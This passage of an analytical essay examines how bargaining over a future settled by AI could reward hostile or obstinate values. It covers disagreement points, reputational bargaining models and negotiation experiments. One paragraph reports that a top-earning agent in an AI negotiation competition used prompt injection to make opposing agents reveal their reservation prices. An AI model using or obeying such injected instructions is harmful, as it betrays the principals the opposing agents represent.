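The larger problem with applying the survey here is that its questions were about condemning evil people, while Yudkowsky's minority would condemn everyone outside it. Suppose 12 percent of people would each send 1 percent of humanity to a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The average person's expected loss is then 0.12 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.12 times the value of heaven, which is unpleasant but far too small to make them give up the future. People who condemn nearly everybody would have the most leverage, and the researchers' measure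 doesn't single them out.

Another objection, made in a reply to Cederborg's post, is that the thought experiment is a type of Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every ordinary consideration. The objector argued that if people's utilities have a lower limit, the lesser and maximum punishments are about equally bad, so nobody would accept the lesser to avoid the maximum. Cederborg agreed that the deal would fail if the lesser punishment were already close to the worst possible. He doubted that it would be, because a far cleverer mind would design the maximum punishment specifically to horrify each heretic, and would not be limited to what the heretic could understand. He added that a probability of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is too large for this to count as Pascal's mugging.

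Limits on utility weaken Cederborg's example, because with one fanatic in a hundred, the worst possible outcome has to be about 100 times as bad as a punishment that is already close to unimaginable. They weaken Yudkowsky's example much less. His utilities are already limited to between −100 and 1, and the 99 percent still prefer an empty future to the draw. His example depends on how far the worst outcome is below zero compared with how far the best is above it.

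That ratio might be much smaller in the future. Evolved animals can probably suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but people might design minds whose best and worst experiences are about equally strong. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, half the population would have to be hostile before an empty future became acceptable to the rest. A hostile 1 percent would lower the others' baseline only from 0.99 to 0.98. Cederborg's general point still holds, because a hostile group has more to trade than any other group of the same size, but the extra is only about as large as its ordinary share. The ratio may not depend on future minds, though, because the delegates speak for people alive at the time of the bargain. Those people may dread hell much more than they look forward to heaven, whatever kinds of minds would live in either.

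### Becoming hostile for the sake of the bargain

Even if hostile people are rare, their number could grow, because others might adopt hostile values to gain leverage. An AI that reads values directly would treat a sincere convert like anyone else who wanted hell, just as it would accept Ada's adopted minimum. Yudkowsky's note concerns genuine preferences, not tactics, and neither he nor Cederborg discusses people who acquire the preference on purpose, so the claim that the incentive extends to them is an inference.

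In one of Cederborg's examples, a man named Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for a benefit that hurts nobody, such as an above-average say over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment Steve wants, the larger the benefit he receives. Cederborg offers this as a reason not to build such an AI, but it could also give people who care about distant galaxies a reason to adopt hostile values if they expect the AI to be built.

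Ada adopts the preference to gain wilderness. If Steve's bargain succeeds, she gets more wilderness and no one is in hell. If it fails, and the random draw is real and falls on her, the new Ada will create the hell. The old Ada would presumably have given up a lot of wilderness to prevent that. The strategy is therefore most attractive to people who already cared little about others, because they would lose least by it. It also depends on the hatred surviving reflection, which is far from certain.

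Few people could decide to become sadists. A belief that certain people deserve to suffer is probably easier to acquire, because it can feel like a commitment to justice. Cederborg contrasts two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering, and Jeff believes that he does too. When Jeff learns that most people would keep eating meat even if they were fully informed and had reflected for a long time, he decides that they deserve punishment. Nobody can tell the two apart in ordinary politics, but in the parliament Jeff alone would have far more power than a large number of activists like Todd. A movement that wanted to win the bargain would have a reason to make members like Todd more like Jeff, and it could do so without anyone in the movement thinking of the change as a tactic.

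### Choosing a different disagreement point

Designers can avoid the random-dictator baseline, as Yudkowsky recommends, but they have to replace it with another baseline. Suppose Ada could poison the river that supplies Ben's towns. This would be as bad for Ben as losing 60 parcels, and as bad for Ada as losing 10, because her wilderness needs the river too. Ben has no way of hurting her. Now suppose she comes to believe that Ben's townspeople deserve a poisoned river, and seeing it happen is worth 20 parcels to her, so she would rather poison it than not. The table shows how many of the 100 parcels the Nash solution awards her with and without this grudge, under different assumptions about what happens if bargaining breaks down.

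| If the talks fail | Ada without the grudge | Ada with the grudge |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays fenced off and nobody can touch the river | 50 | 50 |
| One of the two, drawn at random, decides everything | 50 | 67.5 |
| Each gets half the land and may do as they like | 50 | 85 |
| Each carries out the threat that most improves their bargaining position | 75 | 85 |
| Each does whatever suits them best at that point | 50 | 85 |

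Equal shares are a safe starting point only if people can't use their shares against each other. If Yudkowsky's 1 percent get 1 percent of all resources instead of a 1 percent chance of everything, and each unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the other 99 percent again end up with 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. Preventing this requires protecting each share from the others, and someone then has to define what counts as an attack.

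The fourth row of the table is based on work by John Nash, who in 1953 extended his theory to cases where each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats become the disagreement point. Here Ada has no grudge and would be sorry to poison the river, but she commits to doing it if the talks fail, because it would hurt Ben more than her. She gains 25 parcels, half the difference between the two losses.

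The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value, gives the same result when the parties can make payments to each other. It splits the largest possible total payoff equally, then adjusts the shares based on a hypothetical contest in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains the drawback in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Someone who invents a way to hurt you that you would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it, even if they have no interest in using it. The rule therefore rewards people for inventing increasingly harmful weapons.

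To remove this reward, Diffractor gave up one of the principles behind the CoCo value, that having more options should never leave anyone worse off. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, shows why. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel will do well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay someone whom nature had locked into hurting you, but that doesn't mean you should pay someone who could choose not to.

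The last row of the table shows Diffractor's tentative solution. The fallback must be an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does, without looking ahead to the bargain. The two sides then share the gains from agreement equally. Ada without the grudge has no wish to poison the river once the talks have failed, so she loses her threat and gets 50 again. Diffractor stresses that the method leaves much unresolved, since a game can have many equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties. Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, also aims to stop parties from gaining by making threats.

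But the equilibrium rule gives Ada 85 parcels once she has the grudge. She would then actually poison the river if the talks failed, so the rule counts that as her honest fallback. Because the rule ignores threats that people wouldn't want to carry out, it gives them a reason to start wanting to. The grudge gains Ada 35 extra parcels under this rule, but only 10 under Nash's threats, because there she can already threaten without it. A commenter on Diffractor's post pointed out that if the fallback is an equilibrium, parties have an extra incentive to change their preferences before the bargaining starts. The commenter didn't think this was a strong objection, because the other rules don't reward honesty about preferences either.

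This gap is hard to close. Diffractor would pay a person whom nature had locked into doing harm but refuse to pay one who had a choice. After her conversion, Ada resembles the first person, except that she locked herself in. To tell them apart, a rule would have to consider how she got her values as well as what they are.

Designers could also take the world without the AI as the disagreement point, and allow the AI to do only what leaves nobody worse off than that. One advantage is that nobody can build a hell on a cosmic scale without the AI. But this baseline favours people who are already rich, safe or powerful, because they can more easily do without the AI. It also still rewards hostility, because people can resent others' gains even if they can't harm anyone. Suppose the AI would give 100 people 100 new parcels to share. With ordinary values, each gets one. If Ada comes to dislike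 each parcel that goes to somebody else as much as she likes one of her own, a deal is an improvement for her only if she gets more than half the parcels. The Nash solution gives her 50.5 parcels and everyone else about half a parcel each.

More extreme resentment can make agreement impossible. Cederborg imagines a man named Bob who thinks it so wrong for a powerful AI to let heretics go unpunished that he would rather have no AI. One person like Bob and one who objects to being punished are enough to rule out every improvement that everyone would accept. Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore such preferences unless the people they concern approve.

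### When someone carries out the threat

All of these settlements assume that the parties reach a deal and the harm never happens. Forethought argues that even a small risk of threats being carried out could remove much of the value people hope to gain from bargaining. On some moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and on others, there is a limit to how good the future can be but no comparable limit to how bad. Or some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. In any of these cases, a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good done with the rest. With Yudkowsky's ratio of 100 to 1, half of 1 percent of resources spent this way would destroy about half the value of the future.

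A party with a hostile preference is more likely to carry out the harm than one making a tactical threat. If Ada doesn't care about the river and the talks collapse, she has no reason to poison it unless she has bound herself to. If she holds the grudge, she will poison it gladly. People with hostile preferences may also find it harder to reach an agreement. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that others tend to believe fanatics' threats but not their promises. If a man who thinks you are evil threatens to kill you, you may well believe him, but you would have more doubts if he promised to protect you in return for your help. An AI able to enforce every promise would remove that obstacle, but it would not help with a party who regards any compromise as a betrayal.

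Forethought says that people with sound moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if they always give in and no threat is carried out. A legal system that reliably prevented such threats would protect them, but Forethought doubts that all the groups involved would agree to one, or that it would last.

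## What a reputation for stubbornness is worth

Ada's high minimum and her grudge both helped her because the AI knew they were sincere. When people negotiate for themselves, neither side can be sure the other is sincere, so someone who would happily settle for half can hold out for more and hope to be taken for a fanatic. Economists study this tactic as reputational bargaining. The theory centers on the obstinate type, a bargainer who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. It assumes that people can't read each other's minds, but its calculations also suggest how much a truly obstinate bargainer would gain if the other side could tell the obstinacy was real.

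### One bargainer who might be obstinate

Suppose Ada and Ben take turns proposing how to divide their 100 parcels, and both lose something by delay. Ben is an ordinary bargainer, who takes whatever deal serves him best, and Ada knows it. Ada is almost certainly ordinary too, but Ben thinks there is a small chance that she is an obstinate type who insists on 80. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that if offers come quickly enough, an ordinary Ada gets nearly 80 parcels, however small the chance of obstinacy and however impatient she is compared with Ben. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain this result in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field.

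Ben will put up with delay only if he expects Ada to drop her demand soon. Each time she doesn't, he thinks it more likely that she is obstinate, so after some limited time he would be sure of it and give in. An ordinary Ada knows this, and shortly before that time she would refuse anything much below 80. Ben therefore gains very little by holding out through the last stretch unless she is very likely to drop her demand early in it. If she doesn't, the same is true of whatever time remains, so an ordinary Ada would have to be very likely to drop it at one point after another. Each time she held out, Ben would think it much less likely that she is ordinary, and he would be sure she is obstinate before the stretch ended. So there cannot be a long wait, and he gives in almost at once.

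### Two bargainers who might be

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) let both sides have a reputation for stubbornness. Ada and Ben each demand 60 of 100 parcels. Each knows whether they are obstinate, and thinks there is a small probability, z, that the other is. An ordinary bargainer can either keep demanding 60 or accept the 40 on offer.

Ada gains nothing by softening her demand a little. Only an ordinary bargainer would do that, so Ben would know she was ordinary while she was still unsure about him. She would then be in the position Ben had in Myerson's model, and would soon have to give him what he demanded. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, remarks that revealing oneself as ordinary "basically means admitting defeat". Abreu and Gul prove that this holds whatever the order of offers, as long as both sides can make them often.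 The two sides are left in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

Let delay cost each of them 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 0.1. If Ben waits instead of accepting 40 parcels, he loses 0.1 × 40, or 4 parcels' worth of value a year. If Ada cracks while he waits, he gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. Waiting and accepting are equally good for him if Ada cracks at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a year. If she were any slower, he would accept immediately. If she were any faster, he would be certain to wait, and she would then have no reason to hold out. In general, when i demands a share a_i and j has the discount rate r_j, player i concedes at the rate

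r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

The top of the fraction is what delay costs the opponent, and the bottom is the amount in dispute.

Obstinate people never give in, so every month without a concession makes a bargainer look more obstinate. This reputation grows at the same rate as concessions occur, here 20 percent a year. If Ben starts with a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, that chance rises to 2.7 percent after five years, 7.4 percent after ten, and 100 percent after 23. By then any ordinary bargainer has given in, and only two obstinate ones could still be arguing. They would argue forever, and the chance of that is one in 10,000.

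### The price of a better reputation

Now suppose Ada comes from a movement known for its zealots, so Ben puts her chance of being obstinate at 10 percent, while his own still starts at 1 percent. If both reputations grew at 20 percent a year, Ben would be certain that Ada was obstinate after 11.5 years, when his own reputation had reached only 10 percent. That can't happen. An ordinary Ben would give in as soon as he was certain, so an ordinary Ada would stop conceding shortly before then, and Ben would have no reason to wait that long.

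Both reputations therefore have to reach certainty at the same time, so the side with the weaker reputation must give in at the start with some probability. Ben gives in immediately with probability 0.9. If he doesn't, Ada has more reason to think he is stubborn, and his reputation rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, level with hers from then on. Ada can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 parcels, while an ordinary Ben still gets the equivalent of 40.

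| Ada's chance of being obstinate, when Ben's is 1 percent | Chance that Ben gives in at once | Ada's expected parcels | Ben's expected parcels | Value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 0.8 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 0.9 | 58 | 40 | 2 |

If Ada and Ben make equal demands and are equally patient, the chance that Ben gives in at once is 1 minus the ratio of his reputation for obstinacy to hers. Only the ratio matters, so Ada would get the same 58 parcels if her chance of being obstinate were one in a thousand and his were one in ten thousand. She only needs to seem slightly more likely to be obstinate than he does, and the first small advantage helps her most.

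When the two reputations are equal, nobody gets the missing 20 parcels. Ada and Ben concede at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so the dispute lasts two and a half years on average. By then the land has lost an average of a fifth of its value to them, which is as much as they were fighting over. Abreu and Gul find that, in general, when two equally matched sides both demand a share a, the loss is at least 2a − 1, the amount in dispute.

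A truly obstinate Ada does almost exactly as well as an ordinary one who pretends to be obstinate. In the last row of the table, she can expect 57.9 parcels and the pretender 58. The difference comes from the rare cases in which Ben is obstinate too and she never gives up. So as long as nobody can tell the two apart, someone who can pass for a fanatic has no material reason to become one. The advantage comes from belonging to a group whose members others suspect of fanaticism.

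### Why modest demands can win

The greediest bargainer does not always do best, because Ada's demand also affects how fast her reputation grows. Suppose both sides have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate and Ben demands 60. If Ada demands 80, Ben has only 20 to lose by waiting, so he can be patient. Her reputation grows at 5 percent a year and his at 10 percent, so she now has to give in at once with probability 0.9. She still gets 40, but Ben's expected share rises from 40 to 56.

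If Ada demands 50 instead, Ben has more to lose from delay. Her reputation grows at 50 percent a year and his at 40 percent, so Ben gives in immediately with probability 0.6. Ada expects 46 parcels, 6 more than she would get with the higher demand. Her advantage is larger when obstinate people are rarer, because reputations then start near zero and take longer to build, which gives the faster-growing one a larger lead. If the chance of obstinacy were one in a million on each side, Ben would give in at once with probability 0.94, and Ada would expect 49 parcels.

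Abreu and Gul prove that the delay disappears as obstinate types become vanishingly rare on both sides at the same rate, provided there is an obstinate type for nearly every possible demand. Player i's share then approaches r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r measures a player's impatience. Equally patient players get half each, and a player half as impatient as her opponent gets two-thirds. These are the same shares as in Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model of alternating offers, which has no obstinate types, so in this limit a reputation for stubbornness adds nothing to what a player would get through patience alone.

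This comforting conclusion holds only if obstinacy is about equally rare on both sides. If Ben's chance of being obstinate goes to zero while Ada's stays fixed, she gets the largest share an obstinate Ada might demand.

It also assumes that obstinate people don't choose what to be obstinate about, but someone who adopts a value for gain would. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022), stubborn players choose their demand at the start and can't retreat from it afterward. With that one change, any payoff can arise, even when stubborn players are very rare. How suspicious a demand looks now depends on who people expect to make it, so a modest demand is no longer attractive if everyone takes it as a sign of flexibility.

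The economist Shinsuke Kambe studied a version closer to Ada's situation. Both sides start out ordinary and make their demands. Each then has a known chance of becoming attached to its demand, but neither can see whether the other has. As Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, the two make demands that exactly fit together and settle at once, on terms that leave neither ahead in the race. If Ada has a 10 percent chance of becoming attached and Ben a 1 percent chance, she gets 67 parcels and he gets 33. With equal chances they would have split the land evenly, so her greater tendency to get stuck gains her 17 parcels.

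Alexander Wolitzky has also worked out what share a bargainer can secure, assuming only that the other side acts sensibly on its beliefs, even if they are wrong. A bargainer who announces a plan and becomes committed to it with probability z can guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln z), which is 30 percent for z = 0.1 and 18 percent for z = 0.01. The plan that guarantees this share starts by demanding it, then raises the demand over time just enough to make up for the delay.

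### Do people behave like this?

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the Abreu and Gul model in the laboratory. Two bargainers each named a share. If the shares added up to more than the total, they entered a contest in which each could only insist or give in. Some participants faced a computer that never gave in, and nobody knew whether their opponent was one. As the theory predicts, people copied the computer's demand more often than they did in a control treatment where every opponent was human. But many still asked for an equal split, and those who held out did so for longer than they should have.

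Embrey and colleagues also found signs of "complementary types", whose opening demands are low enough to be compatible with an obstinate opponent's. An evolutionary model described by Fanning and Wolitzky gives a reason to expect them. In the model, obstinate bargainers never die out if sophistication puts ordinary ones at even a small disadvantage. The model also implies that a population can sustain people who demand more than half only if it contains people who are content with the remainder.

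A second experiment measured how often people pretend to be stubborn. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, had 392 students in Norway and Denmark divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent with every rejected offer. In some treatments, one opponent in four was a robot that always demanded 70 percent, and everyone knew it. If both players know that neither is stubborn, theory predicts that whoever proposes first gets 53 percent. In the treatments with robots, 45 percent of first demands were for exactly 70 percent, whereas only about one in ten people asked for more than two-thirds when there were no robots.

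Those one in ten seem to have been genuinely obstinate. They kept making such demands in later games even though others routinely refused, and Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 percent of their participants were obstinate by nature, while about a third were imitating the robots. But this minority did not prompt much imitation by itself. Ordinary people need a shared idea of what a fanatic would demand before they can pass for one, and the experimenters had to supply it.

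Heggedal and colleagues also tested a way to defeat the pretence, proposed by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel. If Ben can get more by leaving than an obstinate Ada would give him, he will leave as soon as he is convinced that she is obstinate. An ordinary Ada therefore gains nothing by convincing him, and bargains normally from the start. In the experiment, a participant could leave with a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30 percent a robot would give them. The share of demands that were for 70 percent fell from 45 to 13 percent. The total earned did not improve, however, because people left more often than they should have, apparently preferring that to accepting an unfair offer.

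The subjects were students playing for the equivalent of 24 to 32 euros, and the experimenters created the fanatics. Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the theory less closely. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) summarize studies of union contracts, in which strikes seem to be more common and longer when the parties are less certain about each other, as the theory predicts. But the disputes end in compromise more often than wars of attrition should, and one side rarely gives in completely.

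### One reputation, several disputes

A settlement over human values would involve many disputes. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) adds a second dispute to the model. A central player negotiates with two others at the same time, everyone sees every concession, and she is obstinate either in both disputes or in neither.

Suppose Ada has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, Ben 1 percent, and a third landowner, Dora, 10 percent. If Ada's disputes with them were separate, Ben would give in to her at once with probability 0.8, and she would give in to Dora at once with probability 0.5. She could give in to Dora and still hold firm against Ben. Once the disputes are linked, giving in to Dora shows Ben that Ada isn't obstinate, so she loses to him too.

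Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the central player never does better than she would in two separate disputes, and that someone in Ada's middle position does worse. Dora also does worse, while Ben, who has the weakest reputation, does better. At first Dora can wait while the other two wear each other down. Ben has to concede at a faster rate than he would in a separate dispute, because otherwise Ada would settle both disputes immediately. His reputation therefore grows faster, so he needs less of it initially and is less likely to concede at the outset. He gains more when Ada has more at stake with Dora. Ada's loss doesn't vanish as obstinate people become rarer, provided their relative numbers stay the same. Linking the disputes makes no difference if Ada starts with a reputation at least as strong as each of the others'.

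A reputation for stubbornness that would help in a single dispute can be a burden to someone with several. For example, a person who wants to pass for a fanatic about forests can't be seen to compromise about rivers.

### When the AI can see who is bluffing

People could not fake stubbornness to an AI that read their values directly. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, a model by Deepal Basak comes close to this case. In the model, some people are obstinate because they prefer no deal to one that gives them less than a certain share, as Ada did after deciding that 60 parcels were worthless. Signals that fully reveal these minimums bring immediate agreement. Partly informative signals can make matters worse, so an AI that read people imperfectly might cause more waste than one that didn't read them at all.

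Suppose Ada and Ben each have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate and each demand 60 parcels. While types are hidden, Ada expects 40 parcels whether she is obstinate or only pretending. If types are visible, two ordinary people split the land equally, so an ordinary Ada expects 49.9 parcels, allowing for the 1 percent chance of meeting an obstinate Ben. An obstinate Ada gets 60 from any ordinary Ben, for an average of 59.4. Everyone is better off than when types were hidden, but an obstinate Ada now expects 9.5 parcels more than an ordinary one, where before she had no advantage.

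Modest demands also lose their advantage. Large demands did badly because they made reputations grow slowly, but a visibly obstinate person doesn't need to build a reputation. If she insisted on 90, she would get it from any Ben who preferred 10 to nothing. Nobody has modelled this for an AI, so these figures are an inference from the theory. They suggest that if an AI can read people's minds, people will have an incentive to become obstinate instead of pretending to be.

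Removing delay has less effect than one might think. Halving both discount rates makes a war of attrition last twice as long but leaves all the payoffs the same, because the parties lose half as much in each year of it. If they lost nothing by waiting, nobody would have a reason to give in, and a simulated negotiation would never finish. The designers would need something else to push the parties towards agreement, perhaps a risk that the talks collapse. A 10 percent annual risk of collapse has the same effect as a 10 percent discount rate, except that the 20 lost parcels become a 20 percent chance of no deal. None of this affects a visibly obstinate Ada, because her leverage comes from Ben having nothing better than what she leaves him, not from wearing him down.

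How much she wins then depends on how the AI treats the stubbornness it sees. If it simulates a negotiation in which she refuses every smaller offer, she gets what she demands. If it represents her refusal as a utility function and computes the Nash solution with lotteries allowed, her expected share is 50 parcels, as it was for the all-or-nothing Ada earlier. If Ben's fallback is better than her offer, she gets no deal.

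In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) study bargaining in which a dispute can be taken to an arbitrator, who knows whose demand has evidence behind it and rules for that side and against a bluffer. The right to call the arbitrator can hurt the person who has it, because people with real evidence go to the arbitrator once they have gathered it, so someone who hasn't gone looks more and more like a bluffer. When justified demands are very rare, the right always hurts its holder. If Ada would on average have her evidence ready within two years, and only she can call the arbitrator, her share falls from 50 parcels to 17.

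Their arbitrator checks whether a demand is justified, while an AI that took people's values as given would check only whether it was sincere.

A less obvious form of the incentive to convert also remains when values are visible. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, analyse a seller who can cut production costs before bargaining over a price. A high cost helps in the bargaining because the seller can credibly refuse any price below it. Suppose the buyer values the product at 100 and the two split the gains equally. A seller with a cost of 60 sells at 80, the same number Ada got by regarding 60 parcels as worthless. If the seller spends money to bring the cost down to 20, the price falls to 60. The improvement is worth 40 in total, but the seller keeps only 20 of that, so they would refuse to spend 30 on it.

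When the buyer can't see the seller's cost, the seller may decline the improvement and the two may waste time haggling. Pei and Vairo find that when the buyer can see it, the haggling stops but the seller's choice is still inefficient. Someone who could learn to be content with less would be in the same position, because the other side would take part of the benefit. Ada could therefore have a reason to keep her current values even if she never adopts an extreme one.

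## Hard bargaining in negotiation experiments

In the reputational models, Ben gives in once he stands to lose more than he could gain by holding out. Real opponents also take offence, and some would rather get nothing than reward a person who has treated them badly. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether tough bargaining still gets better results.

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of bargaining in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A hardline negotiator opens with a high demand and concedes little, while a softline one makes concessions in the hope of getting some back. On average, hardliners won more money, and softline bargaining left people feeling better afterwards. These averages come from 135 results about money and 30 about feelings. More than 7,000 people took part, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press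 summary.

Hardliners gained most when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was a man, when they were told to get as much as possible for themselves, and when they knew the range of deals both sides would accept (the bargaining zone). Softliners did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected the soft approach to do better when failing to reach a deal was likely and costly, but it didn't.

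The finding about the bargaining zone matters for Ada because an AI that read everyone's values would know the zone exactly and could find any deal that met her minimum. But Ada would have to choose that minimum years earlier, without knowing the zone.

Tone also affects the outcome. Jeong, Minson, Yeomans and Gino posed as a buyer looking for an iPhone on Craigslist, and firm messages got larger discounts than friendly ones. In their laboratory study, pairs haggled over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid about 15 percent more (summarized in HKUST 2022). But other experimenters have found that showing positive emotion helps people close deals and win concessions. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) attribute these conflicting results partly to coarse comparisons. They also cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions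 only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. If an AI were bargaining over the long-run future, most people might have very poor alternatives to a settlement, so anger might work better there than in a shop.

### Extreme first offers

Researchers have measured the opening demand better than any other part of hard bargaining. It works through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just considered. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The size of the first offer had a correlation of 0.62 with the value of the agreement to the person who made the offer, so differences in first offers account for about 38 percent of the differences in final terms. When experimenters assigned the offers, ambitious openings beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations,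 which implies that about 87 percent of ambitious openers would do better than the average moderate one.

These figures are probably too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Two corrections for this reduced the 1.14 to 0.56 and 0.32, and the uncertainty range around the 0.56 included zero. The corrections reduced the correlation less, leaving it at 0.37 or more. The gains also fell from 1.17 standard deviations with a single issue to 0.71 with three or more, and a settlement over human values would involve a great many issues.

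A larger problem is that measuring the value of agreements leaves out the talks that failed. Of the 374 results, 320 concern the value of the deal and only 13, from seven studies, concern whether there was one. In those 13, impasses were more common after ambitious opening offers, by 0.42 standard deviations. Under a standard conversion, if moderate opening offers led to a deal 80 percent of the time, ambitious ones would do so about 65 percent of the time. Someone who gets nothing from an impasse would then need to win about 23 percent more in each completed deal to break even. The margin of error is wide, and the break-even figure could be anywhere from 4 to 55 percent.

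In all seven studies, participants negotiated over a single issue, so nobody knows whether ambitious demands cause as many impasses when the two sides can trade across issues. Impasse rates also depend on how the experiment is designed. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) points out that some experimenters leave hardly any room for a deal, which makes impasses more likely, while others reward participants for agreeing, which makes impasses less likely.

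*Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended recipients and caused them to walk away. The size of the effect depended on the balance of power. The offers still worked as anchors, but this benefited the person making them only if the other side stayed.

Petrowsky and colleagues found the same pattern in two new experiments. In one, 1,052 people took the role of a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher last offers from the buyers, and the opening price explained about a third of the variation in those offers. But buyers who faced higher prices thought an impasse more likely and rated the relationship worse, and anger was a main reason for both. In the other experiment, where the two sides had several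 issues to settle, the opening explained only 18 percent of the variation.

Offended people may also remember the offense. *Winning a battle but losing the war* describes opponents who accept a mediocre deal because they have no good alternative, but are then less willing to negotiate with the same person again.

### Warm and dominant AI agents

Experiments with AI negotiators are far larger. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with one another. The agents bargained over the price of a table in a preliminary round, then over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair in the final round. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in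 the contract negotiations.

A separate AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). The same instructions could score high on both. The table shows how much more an agent won, on average, for each 10 extra points of warmth or dominance. "Unclear" marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

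| Negotiation | Talks that ended in a deal | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a table | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | unclear | unclear |
| Price of a chair | 68% | +$0.60 | unclear | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points | unclear | +6 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points | unclear | unclear |

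In three of the four negotiations, warm agents got slightly worse terms in the deals they completed. But they reached so many more deals that they did better overall in all four. Across all talks, including those that ended without a deal, dominance helped only in the negotiation over the chair.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents also run a higher risk of impasse, but their evidence is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. In each of the four negotiations, the direct link between dominance and reaching a deal was too weak to distinguish from zero. Coldness reduced the chance of a deal much more clearly than firmness did. This is mildly encouraging for Ada, since a person can insist on a high minimum and still be pleasant.

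These effects are small. Agents averaged about $28 in the chair negotiation and 1,900 points in the rental one, and warmth and dominance together explained 1 percent or less of the variation in winnings. Entrants wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may have written better ones in other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is much weaker than current systems.

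The entrants' choices may be more relevant to strategic adoption than how their agents behaved. After receiving feedback on their agents' performance in the preliminary round, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, although warmth had helped in that round and dominance had not. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. If people misjudge a negotiation over furniture in this way, some would probably also overestimate what they could gain by adopting more extreme values.

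One of the agents that won the most in price negotiations used prompt injection, a message that gets the opposing AI to follow new instructions. It got opponents to reveal what they would accept and then held out for it. Opponents rated the experience very poorly, placing the agent in the bottom 12 percent on that measure. Its success fits Hüffmeier and colleagues' finding that a hard line works best when the negotiator knows the bargaining zone.

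Smaller studies test how AI agents bargain when given a personality. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), competitive or cunning sellers usually won against altruistic or cooperative buyers, and at high prices, while altruistic sellers won only 15 percent of their 250 games. These results suggest that toughness works against soft opponents, but they are weak evidence of how it does against tough ones. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents argued over a refund. Highly agreeable agents had given up more than 40 percent of their opening position by the end, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents also reached a resolution more often.

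AI agents may be a poor guide to how often people would walk away from a deal. Vaccaro and Curhan describe work by Kirshner and colleagues in which AI agents reached deals more often than humans do. They also describe a study by Qian and colleagues in which AI agents made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while humans conceded less and were refused more often. The two groups did about equally well overall.

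### Acting tough and being uncompromising

Most of the hardliners in these experiments were following instructions, and a negotiator who is only acting tough can settle at the last minute. After her conversion, Ada wouldn't want to settle for less than her minimum. Experiments with assigned tactics therefore probably understate how often someone like her would end up with nothing. They may also understate how much opponents would concede once convinced that she meant it.

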